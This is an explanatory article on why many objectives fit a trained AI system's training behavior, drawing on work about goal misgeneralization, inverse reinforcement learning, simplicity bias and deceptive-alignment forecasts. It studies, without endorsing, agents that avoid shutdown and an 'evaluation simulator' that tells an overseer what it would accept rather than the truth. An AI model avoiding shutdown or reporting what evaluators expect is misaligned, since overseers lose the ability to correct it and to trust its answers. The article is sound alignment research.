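# What fixes a trained AI system's objective when many objectives fit its training behavior

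## The problem: many objectives can fit the same training behavior

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing down what a system should do in each situation. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the system acts, a scoring rule rewards some results, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more common. This procedure shapes what the system does without directly checking what it is trying to achieve, and quite different aims can lead to the same rewarded actions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists this among the sources of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

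When several objectives fit everything a system did in training, what, if anything, makes one of them the system's own? Machine learning researchers have encountered this question in experiments with game-playing agents. Philosophers have discussed older versions of it, such as how to determine what a stranger's words mean and how far evidence can decide between theories.

### An agent in a corridor

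A toy example illustrates most of the problem. A corridor has five cells in a row, and an agent (a system that takes actions) starts in the middle one. At each turn it can step left, right, up or down, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. The rightmost cell holds a coin. When the agent reaches the coin, it receives a reward of 1 and the round ends. Training runs for thousands of rounds, and the coin is in the rightmost cell every time. By the end of training, the agent steps right twice in every round.

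The agent's *policy* is the trained system viewed as a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation, including those that never came up in training. The *reward function* is the rule that scores outcomes, here 1 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. It is also the *training objective*, because the developers trained the agent with it. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent met in training and how often it met each one. Here, the layout was always the same. A situation is *off-distribution* if training never or almost never included it, as with a corridor where the coin is somewhere else. An *objective* is what a policy is said to be trying to bring about. People often write it as a reward function too, which makes it easy to forget that the policy's objective may not be the training objective.

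Getting the coin, reaching the right end, and stepping right whatever is there all fit this agent's behavior equally well. The last is strictly a rule of action more than an aim, but one can also write it as a reward function that gives a point for every attempt to step right. All three are *training-compatible objectives*, meaning that each recommends the actions the policy takes across the training distribution.

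Telling two candidate objectives apart requires a *distinguishing situation*, one in which they recommend different actions. Putting the coin at the left end of the corridor separates the first candidate from the other two, but not those two from each other. Separating them requires a bend in the corridor. For example, one cell to the right of the start, the passage could drop down a cell and then continue right.

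| Corridor | "Get the coin" | "Reach the right end" | Habit of stepping right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, coin at the right end (training) | right, right | right, right | right, right |
| Straight, coin at the left end | left, left | right, right | right, right |
| Bent, coin at the right end | right, down, right | right, down, right | right, then stuck at the wall |
| Bent, coin at the left end | left, left | right, down, right | right, then stuck at the wall |

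More rounds in the original corridor would not help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. When the cheese is there, the best way to reach the corner is also the best way to reach the cheese, so a policy that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese loses no reward.

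Each test rules out some candidate objectives and leaves others. If the agent goes right while the coin is on the left, "get the coin" is ruled out, but the two objectives in the table remain, as do "go to where the coin used to be", "get away from the left wall" and any number of others. If it goes left, "get the coin" still fits, but so does "get the round thing", and telling those two apart would take a test with a coin and a ball in the same corridor. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a real version of this test in the video game CoinRun, where an agent trained with the coin always at the right end generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere.

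### Three separate questions

People who ask what the agent's objective is may be asking any of three questions, and arguments often switch between them.

One could find out which objective training tends to produce by training many agents and watching what they do, or by studying the algorithm's *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learning process settle on one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one a developer ends up with depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

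The question here is which objective one finished policy has now. Suppose we train a hundred agents in the corridor, and when we move the coin to the left end, ninety go right and ten go after the coin. The training process tends to produce agents that go right, but the particular agent we are studying may be one of the ten.

An observer might be able to identify the agent's objective by moving the coin, or by examining the agent's internals and finding a component that tracks the coin's position and steers the moves. Watching more training rounds will not help. An agent could also have a definite objective that nobody has the means to discover.

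Mixing these up leads to familiar mistakes. Saying "We rewarded it for getting the coin, so the coin is its objective" confuses the training objective with the policy's own. Saying "It has reached the coin ten thousand times, so the coin is its objective" treats evidence that fits several candidates as if it fitted only one. A third mistake is to assume that if no test so far has separated the candidates, they don't differ.

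### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

*Underdetermination* means that the available evidence does not single out one answer, even if there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. An observer who knows only this can rule out six oranges, but not one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The shopper did buy a definite number of each, and looking in the bag would settle it. Someone who has seen only the training rounds in the corridor is in much the same position. They can rule out "reach the left end", but many candidate objectives remain. The entry also separates cases in which only the present evidence falls short from cases in which all possible evidence would. The corridor may be the first kind, as long as someone can still move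 the coin or bend the corridor.

*Indeterminacy* is the stronger claim that there is no single right answer, however much evidence anyone gathers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the classic argument for it, by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist among speakers of an unknown language hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits every occasion on which the speakers accept or reject the word, but so does "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of one. Quine held that no further fact makes one translation correct. Noam Chomsky objected that this was only the ordinary underdetermination found in every science, which nobody takes to show that there are no facts about trees and tables. Quine replied that translation is different, because rival translations remain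 open even after a complete theory of nature has fixed every physical fact.

Quine's argument depends heavily on the premise that only observable behavior, and dispositions to behave, count as facts about meaning. Anyone with access to a trained network can also inspect its parameters, so a reader who accepts Quine's reasoning about the linguist may still doubt that it applies to an AI system.

The agent's objective in the corridor could also be indeterminate. Suppose someone listed all the agent's *dispositions*, meaning what it would do in every possible situation, including those that never arise. According to the list, the agent goes for the coin when the walls are gray, goes right when they are white, and wanders about in corridors of more than seven cells. Suppose also that nothing inside the agent represents the coin or the right end. Its policy is then completely definite, but there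 may be no correct answer to whether it was heading for the coin or for the right end during training, and further evidence could not supply one because no evidence is missing. An observer should look for a better test when the objective is underdetermined, but no test will help when it is indeterminate, and the only way to get a definite objective is then to change the system.

### Failures of competence and failures of objective

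A trained system that does badly off-distribution may have lost its skill, or it may have kept its skill and used it for the wrong objective. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent. In a simulated 3D world, the agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know beforehand. During training, it learned to follow a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a *failure of competence*. They then restored the view and replaced the bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot skillfully past the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its past reward. This is a *failure of objective*, usually called *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues an unintended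 objective off-distribution after receiving correct feedback in training.

"After correct feedback" means that the developers had rewarded the right thing all along, so a badly written reward did not cause the failure. A system that exploits a badly written reward scores well on it, but this agent scored terribly.

An AI system that competently pursues the wrong objective can do more damage than an incompetent one. According to Shah and colleagues, an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the one that followed the wrong leader scored well below zero. More skill may even make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions would normally fix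 incompetence, but if the scoring part favors the wrong results, better predictions make the system more efficient at reaching them.

Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish the two failures by calculation in a small grid. They estimated whether a policy's route was more likely to come from an agent heading for a particular square or from a fixed rule with no aim. The probability that the policy was goal-directed was 0.9999 both for a policy that found the goal wherever it was and for one that went to where the goal had been during training. It was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and broke down when the researchers moved its starting point. The grid made the calculation easier because the only possible objectives were squares to reach, and the researchers concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

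Outside such settings, it is harder to tell whether a system is pursuing the wrong objective well or the right one badly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) gives the example of a system that learned to call a tumor malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. The system may apply that rule flawlessly, but to a doctor it looks bad at diagnosis.

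The bent corridor has the same problem. Suppose that the agent walks to the bend and stays there, pushing against the wall, as an agent with a habit of stepping right would. An agent with the objective of reaching the right end might do the same if it had never learned to step down, which it never had to do in training. The physicist Pierre Duhem, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, pointed out that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, so a failed prediction does not reveal whether the hypothesis or an assumption is wrong. A test of an agent's objective also depends on an assumption about its competence, so the table above holds only for agents that can get round a corner.

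### Why the question matters

The corridor example involves only a coin, but the same problem can matter more elsewhere. The candidate objectives lead to the same behavior wherever the developers have looked, but to different behavior in situations nobody has checked, where people will sooner or later use the system. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a case closer to everyday use. Developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The system may learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These objectives produce different answers when the code's faults are too subtle for the engineer to catch, which is when people would most want the system's help. Forecasts about much more capable systems face the same ambiguity. According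 to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, some people expect such systems to pursue reward for its own sake, others expect a patchwork of context-dependent habits, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each group can justify its forecast by arguing that a system with that motivation would do well in training. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

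There are three main answers to what determines a trained system's objective. The first is that the training process determines it, because its inductive biases favor some objectives over others that fit the data equally well. The second is that the system's internal structure determines it, because the objective is whatever goal the system represents internally and uses to choose its actions. The third is that nothing may have determined it yet, since training can leave a system with a definite policy but no definite objective.

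## What training behavior proves and what it leaves open

The three answers differ on what settles a system's objective, but they share the same mathematics of how much anyone can learn about an objective by watching behavior. Most of it comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the reward function behind a given policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that scores well on a given reward function. Scientists have used the method to understand animal behavior, and engineers use it to teach machines from demonstrations when nobody can write down a good reward by hand. Someone who watches a trained system and asks what its objective is has the same problem.

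The standard setting has states (in the corridor, the cells), actions (the steps) and a possibly random rule for where each action leads. A reward function R(s,a,s') assigns a number to moving from state s to state s' by action a. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount rate* γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards over a whole round, and an *optimal* policy is one with the highest expected return.

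### Many rewards for one policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used "degeneracy" to describe the central difficulty that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. One of these is the reward that is zero everywhere. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal for it, so it always solves the inverse problem. It fits an agent that gets the coin, an agent that walks away from the coin and an agent that stands still. Ng and Russell added a preference for rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals by as much as possible. This is a sensible way to choose an answer, but the preference comes from the observer and the behavior gives no support for it.

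Throwing out the zero reward still leaves plenty of others. Take any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, with 0 for states where the round ends. Then build a new reward:

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*, and Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it always leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Shortening the corridor to three cells shows how odd the new reward can look. The agent starts in the first cell, and the coin is in the last. In this example, γ is 0.9, the middle cell has a potential of 10, and the other two have a potential of 0.

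| Step | Original reward R | Reshaped reward R' |
|---|---|---|
| Start cell, right, to the middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Start cell, left, into the wall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Middle cell, right, to the coin | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Middle cell, left, back to the start | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

This agent's best plan is still to step right twice, although anyone who read the last column without the first would guess that it wants to reach the middle cell and avoid the coin. The two steps bring rewards of 9 and then −9. The second is discounted by a tenth, so the return is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, the same as under the original reward. Going back and forth between the first two cells gains nothing, because each round trip brings 9 and then −10, which is discounted to −9.

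This holds in general because the added terms almost all cancel over a whole round. They are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each later potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the state in which the agent began. Every route from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of routes doesn't change.

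### What optimal and noisy behavior pin down

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) characterizes all the reward functions that fit an agent's optimal policy. The policy here includes every action that is best, or tied for best, in every state. A reward function fits if and only if each state s can be assigned a number Ψ(s), the best return available from that state, that meets two conditions. For every optimal action, the expected reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected Ψ of the next state must equal Ψ(s). For every other action, this sum must be less than Ψ(s). Ψ can take any value in each state, and the other actions can fall short by any margin, so optimal behavior shows which actions are best but not how much better they are.

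If Ψ is 0 everywhere in the short corridor, stepping right must bring a reward of 0 and stepping left a negative reward, say −1. This reward function gives the coin no value and only penalizes stepping left. It expresses the habit of stepping right as a reward function, and it fits the training behavior perfectly. A bonus for every step right would fit only an agent that discounts the future steeply, because an agent with γ = 0.9 would do better by stepping back and forth to keep collecting the bonus.

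An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that always acts optimally. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(−βd), where d is the gap between the action's expected return and the best available, and β sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. Larger mistakes are rarer, so their frequencies reveal the sizes of the gaps. Under the original coin reward, stepping left reduces expected return by 0.19 in the middle cell and 0.09 in the start cell. With β at 10, the agent would step right 87 percent of the time in the middle cell and 71 percent in the start cell. Under the reward that only punishes left steps, each left step reduces expected return by 1, and the agent would step right more than 99.99 percent of the time in both cells. An observer who knew β could tell these two rewards apart, but could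 not distinguish the original from the reshaped reward in the table, because both produce the same gaps.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. The other, *S'-redistribution*, changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward the same. An outcome that never happens has no effect on the expectation, so its reward can be anything. The same result holds for agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch start from the fact that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward, and look for a way to identify it from the behavior of agents that receive this bonus.

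All of this assumes that the observer sees the policy in every state. In practice, observers see only the states the agent visits, and an optimal agent never visits most of the states it could reach. Skalse and colleagues show that the unvisited states could have almost any reward, as long as it isn't high enough to make going there worthwhile. In the five-cell corridor, the agent starts in the middle and the coin is two steps to the right. A second prize at the left end, also two steps away, could be worth anything below 1 and the agent would never go for it.

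These are upper limits on what an observer could learn, because they assume unlimited data, complete knowledge of the environment, and a correct account of how the agent turns a reward into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the last assumption is never quite true of people. It is at least as doubtful for a trained network. Without it, an observer can learn even less, because even a complete record of behavior does not show which combination of reward and planner produced it.

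### Which ambiguities matter

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward does not change what an optimal agent does, though it makes a Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes rarer. Potential shaping changes neither agent's behavior, as long as the discount rate stays the same. If two objectives lead to the same actions in every possible situation, anyone concerned with the system's conduct does not need to know which one it has. Skalse and colleagues build their account around the idea that a source of evidence is good enough for a purpose when every reward that fits the evidence would serve that purpose equally well.

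By that standard, inference from behavior does fairly well when the environment doesn't change. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent is Boltzmann-rational and is modeled correctly, any reward inferred from its behavior ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A reward inferred from an optimal agent may rank worse policies incorrectly, but it identifies the best ones correctly, which is enough for anyone who only wants to copy the behavior.

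The guarantees fail once the environment changes. Suppose that in training the start cell has a solid wall above it, so stepping up leaves the agent in place. One candidate reward gives 0 for stepping up into a side room, and another gives 100. Since the agent can't enter the room during training, both rewards produce identical behavior, including how often the agent makes each mistake. If someone then cuts a door through the wall, the agent walks on to the coin under the first reward but goes through the door under the second.

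Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after a change to how the environment works in even a single state. They measure how differently two rewards rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1, and find that some rewards compatible with the behavior are always the full distance of 1 apart in the new environment. The result is strong partly because they allow a reward to depend on where an action leads as well as on the action. A reward that depended only on the state and the action would be the same whether the agent bumped into the wall or went through the door. Even then, the behavior would not determine the reward for what the agent does inside the side room.

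Changing the agent's discount rate can have the same effect. The reshaped reward in the table was harmless because its added terms cancel when the agent uses the same γ as the formula. If the agent instead discounts at 0.5, going right twice brings 9 and then −9, which discounts to −4.5, for a return of 4.5. Going back and forth brings 9 and then −5 after discounting, a net 4 on the first trip, and each later trip brings a quarter of the one before, for a total of about 5.33. The agent therefore never takes the coin, though under the original reward it would still go straight there. Whether an ambiguity between two rewards matters thus depends on the range of changes the system will meet, including changes in its discount rate.

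### The set of objectives that training allows

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually sees an agent that already has its reward. Developers, by contrast, chose the training objective and want to know which objectives the trained policy might have instead. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) formally define this set in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in every state it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. Technically, it also includes the zero reward, since all actions then tie for the highest expected reward.

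They used the set of objectives that fit the training record to argue about shutdown. Suppose a trained agent in a new situation can either shut down, which ends everything, or enter one of three rooms that it can revisit as often as it likes. No reward is negative, and the agent cares a good deal about the future. Any objective in the set that makes shutting down best must give the shut-down state a higher reward than each room, because otherwise returning to the room repeatedly would earn more reward. Swapping the shutdown reward with any one room's reward produces an objective under which the agent prefers that room. Training visited neither place, so the new objective fits the training record equally well. For every objective that favors shutdown, at least three avoid it, so at least three quarters of the objectives related by these swaps avoid shutdown. With n rooms, the share is at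 least n/(n+1).

The step about the training record has a gap. If we change an objective's rewards in unvisited states, it still fits the training behavior only if the agent could not have gained by going to those states from a training state. Skalse and colleagues attach this condition to unvisited states. The step holds when neither the new situation nor the training states can be reached from the other.

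A bigger worry is whether the count applies to actual agents. Krakovna and Kramar argue that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, since most objectives in the set favor avoiding it. They assume that the agent learns a goal at all and that training is equally likely to pick any objective in the set, which they call a simplifying assumption. If training strongly favors a few objectives, the proof still holds but doesn't support the forecast.

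### The honest reporter and the evaluation simulator

Friedl and colleagues reach a more general conclusion from a similar starting point, though their notion of ambiguity is stricter. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between the training objective and another objective if the two have the same set of optimal policies in every range of situations that the developers train on. A reward that is always zero does not qualify, because it makes every policy optimal and the training objective does not. They also require the second objective to *diverge substantially* from the first, meaning that in some possible range of situations, every policy that is optimal for the second does very badly on the first. This rules out harmless changes such as doubling the reward.

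Their Lemma 1 gives two conditions under which a training strategy (the training objective, the choice of data and the learning algorithm together) may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. The first is that the strategy may produce any agent that is *robustly capable* on the training situations, meaning that it acts optimally in all of them. The second is that those situations are ambiguous between the training objective and a substantially divergent one. Under these conditions, the strategy may produce an agent that pursues the divergent objective everywhere outside training, because that agent does as well in training as any agent can. Such an agent misgeneralizes its goal by definition.

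They care most about systems that answer questions. They call an answer *honest* if it reports what the system itself considers most likely, and *truthful* if it is correct. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal and rules a player offside is honest without being truthful. If a system understands its environment well enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also truthful, because its best guess is always right. Developers cannot inspect a system's beliefs to reward honesty directly, but they can reward correct answers, which for such a system seems to amount to the same thing.

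Developers reward answers that *they* judge to be correct. Suppose the code-judging system from the last section judges 1,000 snippets of code, and the engineer labels every one accurately. An honest reporter, which gives its own best guess about the code, scores 1,000. So does a system that predicts what the engineer would say, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*. The two systems give different answers only on snippets with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the honest reporter calls incorrect and the evaluation simulator calls correct.

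Their Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to this situation. Suppose the training objective follows the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some in at least one other range of situations. Then a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Perfect labels don't remove the risk, because it comes from what the evaluator would have said about cases outside the training data.

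Imperfect labels make the problem much worse. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 snippets contain a type of bug that the engineer always overlooks. The honest reporter now scores 980 and the simulator still scores 1,000. Reward now distinguishes the two, but it favors the simulator. Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the system can learn, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Errors that follow no pattern are less dangerous, because a system cannot predict them and may still do best by giving its own view.

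Lemma 1 and Theorem 5.2 both assume that the training strategy is "indifferent between robustly capable agents", meaning that when several agents would all do perfectly on the training situations, nothing in the strategy rules any of them out. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this premise. The theorem does not apply to a learning algorithm that never produces evaluation simulators, for example because they are harder to learn. Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly in their abstract, claiming that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a strategy can base all its feedback on behavior and still favor one agent over another through its network design or starting parameters. The proof does not cover such strategies, and experiments are needed to determine whether real training is indifferent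 in this way.

The theorem shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely that is. A strategy that produced one once in a billion runs would satisfy it, and so would one that produced nothing else. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so it does not cover systems whose concepts have no counterpart in the developers' language. It is a solid result against certainty, but judging how worried to be about a particular system requires evidence about what its training tends to produce. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but one direction they suggest is to use the system's internals when giving feedback, which would end the reliance on behavior alone.

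### Beliefs are open too

An agent's actions depend on the effects it expects them to have as well as on its objective, and training behavior can leave those expectations open even when the objective is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, treat an AI system as if it had a *world model*, a set of cause-and-effect rules, and chose the action that the model predicts will bring the most utility. They use this to describe the system's behavior and don't claim that anything inside the system resembles such a model. They also assume that the system is *grounded* in its training environment, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions there.

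Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Its objective is a good outcome for the patient. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and nobody can tell directly which kind a patient is. The question is what the AI will do for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Each pair in the table gives the result of treatment 0 and then of treatment 1.

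| Kind of patient | Natural blood pressure | Good outcome in training? | Pressure fixed at 1, first model | Pressure fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share with a good outcome | | 2/5 / 3/5 | 1/5 / 4/5 | 4/5 / 2/5 |

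In training, the two models agree on every patient, so both fit any amount of data, and an AI with either model would prefer treatment 1. With blood pressure fixed at 1, the first model predicts that treatment 1 works for four fifths of patients and treatment 0 for one fifth. The second predicts that treatment 0 works for four fifths and treatment 1 for two fifths. An AI with the first model would therefore keep giving treatment 1, while an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0.

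The table also shows why the two models can differ. Patients of kinds 1 and 4 already had a blood pressure of 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing, and the two models must agree about them. Nobody observed the other three kinds at a blood pressure of 1, so a model can predict any outcome for them there.

This complicates every test of an objective. Suppose the AI meets patients on the second drug and switches to treatment 0, which is in fact the worse choice. The switch doesn't prove that the AI's objective was never the patients' health, because an AI with that objective and the second world model would also switch. Similarly, an agent in the corridor that goes right while the coin is on the left may be indifferent to the coin, or it may have learned that coins are always at the right end.

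### What an observer can still rule out

Bellot and colleagues conclude that some prediction is still possible. They call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative under every world model that fits the data. If the observer can rule out all decisions but one, the AI is *strongly predictable*. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if it rules out the dangerous decision.

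Their Theorem 1 gives the exact test for cases where an outside intervention fixes some variable, like the drug that fixes blood pressure. When the AI has no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out a treatment exactly when its best case consistent with the data is worse than another treatment's worst case. In the example, treatment 0 certainly works for kind 4 and might work for all three unobserved kinds, so its best case is 4/5. Treatment 1 certainly works for kinds 1 and 4, so its worst case is 2/5. The observer therefore cannot rule out treatment 0. They cannot rule out treatment 1 either, because its best case is 5/5 and treatment 0's worst case is 1/5.

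Bellot and colleagues express this as the gap in expected utility between the treatments, as the AI sees it. Given the data, treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by as much as 0.4, or better by as much as 0.8. Without any data, both limits would be 1. The behavior therefore narrows the range, but not enough to rule out either choice.

The test succeeds with other numbers. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients in training already had a blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 1 worked for 72 of those 90 and treatment 0 for 18. World models that fit the data can then differ only about the other 10 patients. The worst case for treatment 1 is 72 in 100 and the best case for treatment 0 is 28 in 100, so every grounded AI with this objective would choose treatment 1. The more often training included the condition that the new situation imposes, the more an observer can rule out. The converse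 of the theorem also holds. Whenever the test fails, two world models fit the data but lead to different decisions, so no other analysis of the same behavior could do better.

How much the observer knows about the change matters just as much. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, Theorem 3 shows that they cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data. Some knowledge helps a little. In one variant, the AI moves to older patients, 90 percent of whom have a blood pressure of 1, up from 40 percent in training. Treatment 1 could then be worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.55 in the AI's estimation, while the bound on how much worse treatment 0 could be stays at 1.

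A theorem of Richens and Everitt, which Friedl and colleagues also rely on, shows that an AI that acted optimally under *every* change to its environment must have learned the true causes at work in it. That would close the gap between the two medical models. But the theorem takes the AI's objective as given, and the objective is what the observer was trying to find out. Relaxing the assumption that the AI is grounded, so that its beliefs may be slightly off even in training, widens the bounds in the medical example from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.55 and 0.88.

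Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI with both unknowns at once. Suppose its measure of health overlaps with the developers' but isn't the same. If at least 90 percent of patients who are healthy by the developers' measure are also healthy by the AI's, then by the AI's measure treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by up to 0.64, and treatment 0 could be worse than treatment 1 by up to 0.82. If nothing is known about how the two measures are related, both figures rise to 1, and the observer knows no more than before seeing any behavior.

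## The view that the training process favors some objectives

Real training strongly favors some of the objectives that fit over others, though some of the results above assume it doesn't. Krakovna and Kramar gave every training-compatible objective an equal chance, and Friedl and colleagues assumed a training strategy that rules out none of the robustly capable agents. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk, Hubinger repeats an example from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to sort pictures into two classes. In training, one class always shows a blue shape of one kind and the other a red shape of another kind, so sorting by color and sorting by shape work equally well. If someone then swaps the colors, the network always sorts by color. Since the labels fit both rules, the preference must come from the network's design and the learning algorithm.

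The first of the three answers is that preferences like this one settle the objective. They work in two ways. Before any data arrive, the network's design makes some solutions much easier to reach than others, which amounts to a statistical *prior*. During training, reward strengthens whatever inside the system produced the rewarded behavior. Someone who holds this view can accept everything in the last section about what behavior leaves open and still say that the objective has a definite cause.

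### Simple functions fill more of parameter space

Each complete setting of a network's parameters makes it compute one *function*, which gives one output for every possible input. Many settings compute the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured how unevenly the settings divide among the functions. They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set the parameters at random up to ten billion times, without training the network, and counted how often each function came up.

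Some functions came up again and again in ten billion draws. If every function had the same chance, the draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. The researchers estimate that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were simple. *Complexity* here means the length in bits of the shortest description of a function. Nobody can compute this exactly, so Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated it by how well the list of 128 outputs compresses. A function that always answers "no" compresses to almost nothing, and a random list of answers hardly compresses at all. A general result about maps from inputs to outputs gives the bound

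P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters compute the function f, K(f) is its complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. This is only an upper limit, but on a logarithmic scale the functions that random sampling produces usually lie close to it. Suppose that a is 1 and that two functions both lie at the limit, one of them with a description 10 bits longer. The longer one is less probable by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Twenty extra bits cost a factor of about a million. With a at 0.5, ten extra bits would cost only a factor of 32.

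An idealized case shows where the powers of two come from. If the parameters are a memory of N bits and a function takes K bits to write down, the other N − K bits can hold anything without changing what the network does. So 2^(N−K) settings compute this function, a share of 2^−K of all settings. Real networks don't store programs like this, but the measured bias has roughly the same form.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), connect this to training with Bayes' rule. They treat a function's share of parameter space as its prior probability and the training data S as evidence:

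P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

In Bayes' rule, P(f|S) = P(S|f)P(f)/P(S), the likelihood P(S|f) is 1 if the function f gets every example in the training set S right and 0 if it doesn't. For two functions that both fit, only P(f) can differ, so the odds between them are the same after training as before. If the same holds for objectives, the odds between any two that fit the training data depend only on the prior.

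Their experiment used the same kind of seven-input task. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got every answer right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training data, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than guessing on the test inputs. The networks did far better, as long as the function they were meant to learn was simple.

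To show that the bias toward simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened it. In networks of a certain type, drawing the starting parameters from a wider range makes complex functions more probable, and networks that started this way did much worse on simple targets. Even with the weakened bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the complex functions together were still more probable than the simple ones. In the ordinary networks, a function's probability falls at roughly 2^−K, which cancels this growth and gives each level of complexity about the same total probability.

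The bias toward simple functions does not distinguish the right simple function from a wrong one. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly, and the strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target. The bias favors an intended objective only if that objective is simple in the network's terms.

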